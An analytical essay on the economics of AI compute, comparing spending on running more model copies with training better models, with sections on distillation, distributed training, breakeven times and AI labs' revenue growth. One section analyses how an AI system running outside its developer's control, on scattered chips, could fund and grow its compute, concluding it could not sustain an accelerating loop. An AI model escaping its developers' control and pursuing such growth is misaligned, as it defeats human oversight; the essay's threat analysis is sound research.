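OpenAI could have used the same methods on GPT-4.5, or kept training a smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the experimental compute and the training tasks. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. Although its final training run was cheaper, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

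This saving was largest while post-training was a small part of the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million of post-training would become $200 million in eight months, and tripling it would then be expensive. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4. Toby Ord writes in his GovAI paper that Grok 4 doesn't seem to have improved much as a result, though he calls the evidence inconclusive. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that OpenAI would return to larger training runs with GPT-6, which fits OpenAI's statement about Astra.

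A company without a strong model of its own can start from open weights, which their developer has published for others to use. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) changed how safely three small Qwen3 models behaved. The full process took three to five days per model on a workstation with four chips. Because the aim was narrow and the models were small, the result is weak evidence of how much time and compute a company would need to improve a frontier model's general ability.

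Distillation means training one model on another's output. The student can learn from worked solutions, which saves much of the trial and error that went into training the teacher. Assuming 2,000 tokens each, the 13 million Claude exchanges would total 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of a 30-trillion-token training set. MiniMax would still have needed a capable model to train on them. Distillation can't easily take a developer past the frontier, because somebody must first have a better teacher.

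### When inference becomes training

A leading developer can make its own teacher model by running its current model with more inference compute. Ord's Forethought paper explains how this worked in AlphaGo Zero, a program Google DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go.

AlphaGo Zero began with an untrained network, M₀, that estimated which moves a strong player would choose in a given position and who would win. To play a move, the program used these estimates to guide a search through thousands of possible continuations. The search made M₀ play better without changing its weights, a step that Ord calls amplification. After 25,000 games against itself, the program trained the network to predict the moves that the search had favoured and the results of the games. This distillation step produced M₁. Without search, M₁ played better than M₀ did. With search it played better still, so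 the program could use its games to train M₂.

Within 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. The full run took 40 days and 29 million games, enough for more than a thousand rounds of this process.

The final network had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it, a gap that corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to one in a single game. The network alone played about as well as a human professional, so distillation had moved a lot of ability into the weights, but the program still needed search during play to perform at its best.

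Ord suggests doing the same with language models. A developer could have a model reason at length about each problem, then train a new model to give the resulting answers directly. When the new model reasoned at length, it would start from a higher level. Ord cites reports that OpenAI trained o3 with the help of many runs of o1.

Suppose a developer makes 100 attempts at each of 100,000 problems, and each attempt uses 50,000 tokens and has a 1% chance of success. The developer generates 500 billion tokens and solves about 63,000 problems. Keeping one solution to each solved problem leaves only 3.2 billion tokens to train on. Training takes three times as many operations per token as generation, but it still uses only about 2% as much compute as generating the attempts, so nearly all the compute for the new weights is inference. Generation and training together take less than 1% as much compute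 as pre-training the same model on 30 trillion tokens.

Running copies and training a better model are then no longer separate uses of compute. The 500 billion tokens count as inference if the developer only wants the 63,000 answers, and as part of training if it also uses them to update the weights. The difference matters when similar problems come up again. At a 1% success rate, each new problem needs about a hundred attempts on average. If training raised the rate to 10%, each would need about ten.

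It isn't clear how far language models can improve this way. In Go, the rules determine who won. Mathematics and programming often have checks that are almost as good, but there is no comparable check for an essay. Ord proposes generating many essays, having the model edit them several times, and keeping only the best, which works only if the model can judge them. He also warns that progress might soon stop, each round might need a larger model, or developers might need years to solve the engineering problems.

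### Where the chips have to be

A large training run requires closer coordination among chips than running copies does. In standard pre-training, all the chips work from the same version of the weights. After each step they have to combine their updates before any can continue, so one slow or broken chip can hold up the rest. Copies can run independently on small groups of chips, so a chip failure interrupts only the requests its group is handling.

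Failures become common in very large clusters. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, calculates the average time between them as

time between failures in the cluster = time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips.

If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 100,000 has a failure about every five minutes.

Google's method divides the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the weights and train on different data. After a number of steps, each group sends the changes in its weights to a central program, which merges them and returns the result. Earlier versions made every group wait for all the others. In the new version, the central program continues once enough groups have sent their changes, and groups that fail can rejoin later.

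The table gives the share of chip time spent on useful training in Google's simulations. "Elastic" training continues on the remaining chips after a failure but has to pause to reorganise them.

| Chips | One group, not elastic | One group, elastic | Eight groups, elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

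*Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement (Douillard, 2026), compares 88% with a baseline of 27%. The elastic figure of 58% is a fairer baseline, and the gain over it is still large.

Groups that exchange updates less often can also be much farther apart. Douillard reports that, in simulation, training across eight data centres would need a connection of 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198. In a real test, Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Models trained with the new method scored 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% with standard training.

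Frontier developers already train models across more than one site, but with much faster connections. *Multicluster training* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters and Google trained its first Gemini models at several sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes new data centres built to work together on a single training job. The Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World’s First AI Superfactory'*, and are connected by a dedicated fibre-optic link.

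Three US nuclear weapons laboratories have trained language models jointly on their own supercomputers. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) reports that the labs sent weights between sites while restricted data stayed where it was. Its training speed results are for a model with only 8 billion weights.

Nobody has publicly shown that ordinary connections are enough to train a frontier model. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) predicts that models with 70 billion weights or more will need new methods, partly because models that use only some of their weights for each token are hard to divide between sites. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, finds promising results for models with a few billion weights but no clear measurements of how costs change with model size and the distance between sites.

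A developer with chips scattered across many small sites will therefore usually get more from them by running copies of a model than by training a better one. It could also use them to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, which is also inference, as long as each site regularly receives the latest weights. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says training now includes many kinds of work with different requirements, and that the company's linked data centres can reassign chips from one kind to another. A developer has less need to keep all its chips together when more of training consists of generating text.

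### Runs that disappoint

A training run may also fail to produce a better model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5 that OpenAI released under a lesser name. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute without clearly beating the best models from other companies.

If a new model is no better than the old one, the developer loses the compute and time spent on it but can keep using the old model. A run that would raise output by 15% if it succeeded, but had a one-in-three chance of no improvement, would raise output by 10% on average. A large developer can attempt several such runs, while for a small company one failed run could use up most of a year's compute. Some of the R&D spending outside final runs pays for small experiments that reduce the risk by ruling out bad ideas before the final run.

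Running more copies carries a commercial risk instead. The model will perform as before, but customers may leave if a competitor releases a better one. Epoch AI thinks this kind of pressure helped push OpenAI towards a quicker route for GPT-5. OpenAI responded by training a smaller model for less time, rather than serving more copies of the model it already had.

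## Which use drives a compounding loop

In the resource loop, a company spends its earnings on more chips, then divides those chips between running more copies and training again. Over several rounds, a use of compute that earns less at first can end up far ahead because it raises what every later chip earns.

### Doubling both kinds of compute

Epoch AI works out how output grows with compute from two assumptions. The first is that running twice as many copies of the same model doubles the output. The other is that training compute trades for inference compute at a constant exchange rate, c, so a developer can divide training compute by any factor x and keep the same output by multiplying inference compute by x^c:

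f(T, I) = f(T ÷ x, I × x^c).

Setting x equal to T turns the right-hand side into f(1, I × T^c). Since output is proportional to inference compute, it follows that

output ∝ I × T^c.

Doubling the number of copies doubles the output. Doubling both the number of copies and the training compute multiplies the output by 2^(1+c), which is 4 if c is 1, 2.8 if c is 0.5, and 5.4 if c is 1.43, the value implied by Toby Ord's rule of thumb.

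In Epoch AI's example, a developer starts with 10²⁶ operations for training and 10²⁶ for inference. Adding another 10²⁶ to either would double its output, because c is 1. Adding 10²⁶ to both would double its total compute and quadruple its output.

One objection is that training and inference compute can substitute for each other only over a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI answers that a developer that increases both together never has to move far from its current ratio. Suppose substitution works only while training compute is between a tenth of inference compute and ten times as much, and that c is 1. A developer with 10 units for training and 1 for inference could get the same output from 1 unit for training and 10 for inference. If it then cut inference a hundredfold, to 0.1 units, its output would also fall a hundredfold. It would now have a tenth of its original compute for each use,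 and the ratio would have stayed within the limits throughout. Reversing these steps shows that ten times as much of both gives a hundred times the output.

### Reinvesting in copies or in both

Epoch AI then imagines an economy in which AI systems make computer chips and all the new chips go to running or training more AI. K is the number of chips and q is the share used for training:

dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c

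dT/dt = q × K.

If q is zero, training compute (T) never changes. Each chip then helps make new chips at a constant rate, so the number of chips (K) doubles at regular intervals. If q is above zero, T rises with K, and each doubling of both multiplies the growth rate by 2^c. Growth that speeds up in this way is called hyperbolic.

Epoch AI plots the case where c is 1, half the chips go to training, and K and T both start at 1. The table compares this case with an economy that starts the same way but uses every chip to run copies.

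| Time (in doubling times of the copies-only economy) | Chips, copies only | Chips, half used for training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 59 |

An economy that only runs copies stays ahead of one that splits its chips evenly between copies and training for just over three doubling times, when both have about nine times as many chips as they started with. Using a smaller share for training would put an economy ahead sooner. With a quarter of its chips used for training, it would have about 11 times its starting number after three doubling times, compared with 8 times with no training. After the even-split economy takes the lead, it grows so fast that these equations give it infinitely many chips after about 4.5 doubling times, so at least one of the assumptions must fail before then.

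Several assumptions about this economy favor a compounding loop. They are that chips never wear out, that each training operation immediately improves every copy, and that no experiments are needed to find out what to train. Forethought treats limited compute for experiments and months-long training runs as the two main obstacles to such a loop.

### If copies don't add up

With the parallel exponent, λ, included to allow for losses in teamwork, output becomes

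output ∝ I^λ × T^c.

A developer that reinvests only in copies then adds chips at a rate proportional to K^λ. If λ is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and each doubling takes 2^(1−λ) times as long as the one before. At λ = 0.5, the tenth doubling takes about 23 times as long as the first.

If the developer increases training and inference in proportion, output grows as K^(λ+c). Growth speeds up if λ + c is above 1, stays steady if it equals 1, and slows down if it is below 1. Better models can therefore make up for the diminishing returns from running more copies. Most estimates of c in the literature are between 0.5 and 2, so a λ of 0.5 would usually be enough for growth to speed up. It would not be enough if c were as low as Ord's figure for reinforcement learning.

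But this condition is too easy to meet if a better model is worth no more than having more copies. In the formula above, tenfold more training replaces c ÷ λ orders of magnitude of inference, not c. If the measured exchange rate is correct and also holds for teams, the formula should be (I × T^c)^λ, and growth speeds up only if λ × (1 + c) is above 1.

| λ | c needed if training improves the whole team's work | c needed if training only replaces copies |
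|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0 | above 0 |
| 0.75 | above 0.25 | above 0.33 |
| 0.5 | above 0.5 | above 1 |
| 0.25 | above 0.75 | above 3 |

Which column applies depends on why doubling the number of copies less than doubles progress. If some steps have to wait for others, a better model can do those steps faster too, so the middle column is more accurate. If the copies are all searching for the same few good ideas, a model that only searches more efficiently will run out of them sooner, as extra copies would. Nobody has measured λ and c on the same large project, so it isn't clear whether growth would speed up when λ is around 0.5.

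The split of compute that gives the most output from a given number of chips also depends on λ. If output is proportional to I^λ × T^c, where I is the compute used to run copies and T is the compute used for training, training should get c ÷ (λ + c) of the total. At c = 1, that share is half if copies add up perfectly (λ = 1) and two thirds if λ is 0.5.

### Prices and ceilings

A company has to sell its output before it can buy chips, and selling more usually means charging less. Epoch AI's calculation holds prices constant. If customers instead buy ε% more for each 1% fall in price, revenue grows as output to the power of 1 − 1/ε.

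If ε is 2, revenue grows only as the square root of output. A company with λ and c both equal to 1 would get four times the output from twice the chips, but only twice the revenue, so its growth would be steady rather than accelerating. A company that only added copies would get 1.4 times the revenue from twice the chips, and its growth would slow. If ε were below 1, selling more would reduce revenue. Falling prices therefore weaken both kinds of loop, but a smaller fall is enough to stop a loop that runs only on copies from compounding.

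Chips can also become more expensive as companies compete for them. The Hindustan Times article *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that Anthropic is paying higher prices for scarce computing power, and that the company warns in its prospectus of heavier use of expensive short-term compute.

Training also improves a model at any given task only up to a point, after which only running more copies can increase output. Epoch AI points out that no model can write an original token with less than about one operation. If returns to training increased forever, a developer with enough chips would eventually need less than that, which is impossible.

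The loop can continue past such a ceiling if better models can do new kinds of work. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that revenue may follow a series of S-shaped curves, each starting when models become good enough for something new. OpenAI earned a reported $28 million in 2022, when its main product for most of the year was GPT-3. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised that to $1 billion a year in 2023. Coding agents may have crossed a similar threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, according to You and Bye.

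A smooth formula like I × T^c doesn't capture such thresholds. A developer whose model is just short of one could gain far more from a little training than c implies, and running extra copies wouldn't get the model over the threshold. A developer whose model has just crossed a threshold may be able to sell it for years without further training.

### How long a better model takes to pay back

In a simple example, a developer has 100 units of chips, each of which produces one unit of output per month when running the current model. The developer uses half of the chips for three months to train a new model, which takes 150 unit-months of compute. It then uses all of the chips to serve the new model.

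Over 12 months, the old model would have produced 1,200 units. The developer that trains produces 150 in the first three months, so it needs 1,050 from the other nine. The old model would have produced 900 in that time, so the new one must do 17% more work per chip to break even. Over four months, the new model has only one month to make up the difference, so it must do 150% more work per chip.

In general, if training takes a share f of the fleet for L months and the developer counts output over H months, the gain per chip, g, must satisfy

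g > f × L ÷ (H − L).

A growing fleet makes training easier to justify, because the new model runs on more chips than the developer gave up to train it. The last column below assumes the fleet grows fourfold a year, roughly as OpenAI's compute did in 2024 and 2025.

| Months counted | Gain needed, constant fleet | Gain needed, fleet growing fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 150% | 120% |
| 6 | 50% | 35% |
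| 12 | 17% | 8% |
| 24 | 7% | 1.4% |

These figures cover only the final run. If experiments and other research bring the total to ten times the final run's compute, the new model takes 1,500 unit-months, more than the constant fleet provides in a year. If the final run's share of the total matches Denain and Wu's estimates for three companies, the total would be about 660 to 1,560 unit-months. A developer with this fleet would have to train a much smaller model, spread the research over several years, or borrow most of it from others.

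Growth also changes this result. A fleet that began at 100 units and grew fourfold over the year would provide about 2,600 unit-months, so 1,500 would be 58% of the year's compute. If the fleet grew fourfold again in the second year, a new model released at the start of that year would make up those 1,500 unit-months within 12 months by doing about 14% more work per chip. This assumes the fleet grows at the same rate whatever the developer does. If its growth depends on current sales, giving up 58% of the first year's output could slow that growth a great deal.

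The expected gain depends on the size of the new training run relative to the old model's. If methods haven't changed, a model trained from scratch needs 17% more training compute than its predecessor to do 17% more work per chip when c is 1, and 36% more when c is 0.5. A run of 150 unit-months would break even over a year only if the old model's run had taken less than about 129 unit-months when c is 1, or 110 when c is 0.5. Better algorithms would raise these limits, but a small fleet that already runs a model from a very large training run is unlikely to produce a better one from scratch.

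### A frontier laboratory

A frontier lab has a large, growing fleet and can use a new model on all of it. It can also raise money on the promise of better models. For such a lab, training usually recoups the investment within a year, and the losses from having copies work on the same project matter less because customers bring it millions of separate tasks.

Anthropic's recent models give a rough idea of the gains available. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports Anthropic's claims that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% compared with Fable 5. Anthropic says it preserved its margins, so its own costs probably fell by similar proportions. The same spending would then complete about 67% more tasks with Opus 5.5 and 33% more with Fable 5.1.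 In the constant-fleet example, a 67% gain would make up for the compute used in the final run a little over five months after training began, and a 33% gain would do so after seven and a half months.

The actual times needed to recover the development compute could be quite different, because Anthropic doesn't say how much it used to develop the new models, and some of the saving may come from better serving software rather than better weights. But for a company with more demand than its chips can serve, each such gain has the same effect as immediately adding copies.

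Anthropic runs its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose the split between uses. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and many of its contracts require payment whether or not it uses the chips. Under those contracts, moving a chip from training to serving saves no money, and it takes compute away from the next model to sell more of the current one. Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as saying that its central business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

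### A company that rents chips to run an open model

A company that runs someone else's open model gets the benefit of a large training run without paying for it. Suppose it rents 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour each, or about $17.5 million a year. At 25% of their rated speed, a typical figure for pre-training in Denain and Wu's estimates, the chips can do about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. Training a model with as many active weights as Kimi K2.6 on an assumed 30 trillion tokens takes about 5.8 × 10²⁴. That would occupy all 1,000 chips for nearly nine months and, if everything went well, produce a model roughly equivalent to one the company could have downloaded.

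A small developer would also have to pay for experiments, and copying others would let it skip only some of them. Epoch AI notes that large developers copy from small ones too, so copying doesn't clearly help the small ones catch up.

Post-training is more realistic. If it takes 5% of the fleet's compute over a year, the adapted model has to do only about 5% more work per chip to make up for it. A company with one kind of customer might manage that easily. The main risk is that someone soon releases a better open model. If that happens four months after the work begins, the adapted model has little time to recoup the compute used to train it, though the company can reuse its training tasks and data on the new weights.

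Running more copies drives most of this company's loop, so its growth depends on its profit margin. If each dollar spent on chips brings in $1.05 after other costs, and the company reinvests everything each month, its fleet grows by about 80% a year. At $1.02, it grows by 27%. Competitors can rent the same chips and run the same weights, so they will tend to push the margin down.

A company that never changed its weights would soon struggle to compete. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls five- to tenfold a year. If prices follow, the price of the company's tokens would fall by at least 80% within a year. Better chips and software would lower its costs too, but by less than for competitors that also switched to better models. The company could avoid this by adopting each new open model, but training would still drive its loop, even though someone else did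 the training.

### An operator with scattered compute

Some operators can get chips only in small numbers at many sites, and may lose them at any time. An AI system running outside its developer's control could be in this position, and so could a group that no large cloud provider will serve.

Such an operator would find large-scale training very hard to justify, because each lost site sets the run back and the new model takes months to make up for the compute used to train it. Suppose the operator uses half of its chips for three months to train a model, and loses 10% of its remaining chips every month without replacing them. To break even over the fleet's remaining life, the new model would have to do about 19% more work per chip than the old one. If the operator lost 30% a month, the new model would have to do about 96% more. Both figures are for a run that takes no more compute than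 it would on a single reliable cluster.

Running more copies suits scattered chips better than training does, but losing chips still slows the loop. If each dollar spent on chips would normally earn $1.10, but the operator lost a tenth of the chips it bought before they earned anything, it would get back only 99 cents per dollar and its fleet would shrink.

This operator would also have to compete for customers with companies that run the same open weights on cheaper, more reliable chips. A stolen or unreleased model better than anything on the market could give it a much higher margin, but without training it would lose that advantage as other models caught up. Most of the world's AI compute lies outside the leading laboratories, but most of that belongs to other large companies and isn't generally available. The operator might grow quickly from a small start, but it couldn't drive an accelerating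 loop on its own.

### What growth in revenue and compute can tell us

OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026, according to estimates by You and Bye. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending has also grown, by about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

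Anthropic's finances allow a rough, direct estimate of the returns to compute. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives the company's revenue as $41 million in 2023 and $4.59 billion in 2025, a 112-fold increase. Its compute spending rose about 17-fold over the same period, from $433 million to $7.3 billion, so revenue grew roughly as compute spending to the power of 1.67. If copies add up perfectly, c is about 0.67, which is well within the range of other estimates.

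This agreement means very little, because when training and inference compute grow at the same rate, the formula I^λ × T^c predicts revenue growth from only the sum of λ and c. A λ of 1 with a c of 0.67 fits exactly as well as a λ of 0.5 with a c of 1.17, even though copies account for most of the growth in the first case and training does in the second.

The exponent also isn't stable. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose about 2.5-fold from the previous quarter and its compute spending rose about 1.65-fold, which gives an exponent of 1.8. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 45%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that the company earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute, down from $2.08 in the second quarter. Compute spending must therefore have grown by about 77%, which gives an exponent of 0.65. The technology can't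 have changed that much in three months. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to competition from GPT-6 Astra.

Competition is a reason to treat one company's figures with care. A better model can win customers from a rival, which raises its developer's revenue by more than it raises the industry's. You and Bye combine Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures partly to remove this effect, but the total isn't quite consistent, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share.

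Anthropic's two uses of compute didn't grow at exactly the same rate, which makes their effects slightly easier to separate. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its spending on serving customers grew 2.3-fold and its revenue grew 14-fold. If revenue per dollar of serving had stayed the same, revenue would have grown only 2.3-fold. Instead, revenue per dollar rose sixfold, and better models are an obvious explanation. But Anthropic may also have used its chips more fully, improved its serving software, or bought cheaper inference capacity. Demand was also growing while compute was scarce, which would have helped it keep prices up.

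Customers' habits change slowly too. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, as more people found uses for them. Some of today's sales are therefore a delayed result of training done a year or two ago. Serving those customers takes more copies now, but they might never have come without the earlier training.

The growth figures don't show that revenue paid for the compute, either. OpenAI's annualised revenue was a little over $40 billion in August 2026, and Epoch AI reports that the company had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute that year. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $132 billion of it in cash and short-term investments, so revenue seems to have covered most of its costs until then. But Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest new contracts would cost about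 $103 billion a year on average, more than twice its annualised revenue in the second quarter. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) likewise says that the largest laboratories' plans far exceed their current profits. Investors are paying for chips in advance because they expect better models and more customers.

If the whole loop were speeding up, growth in the chip supply should eventually accelerate. So far it hasn't clearly done so. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. Large developers' compute has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the supply. If their compute kept growing fourfold a year while the world's compute grew 2.5-fold, a 25% share would reach 100% in about three years. After that, their growth would depend on how fast manufacturers could make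 chips.

Chip spending is still rising quickly. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* reports that five large technology companies made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. But expected profits can make investment grow that fast whether they come from more copies or better models.

To separate the effect of running more copies from the effect of a better model, a developer would have to change one at a time. It could add chips for some customers while keeping their model the same, and give others a new model without adding chips. Developers probably have similar internal data from product launches and capacity shortages, but they haven't published it.
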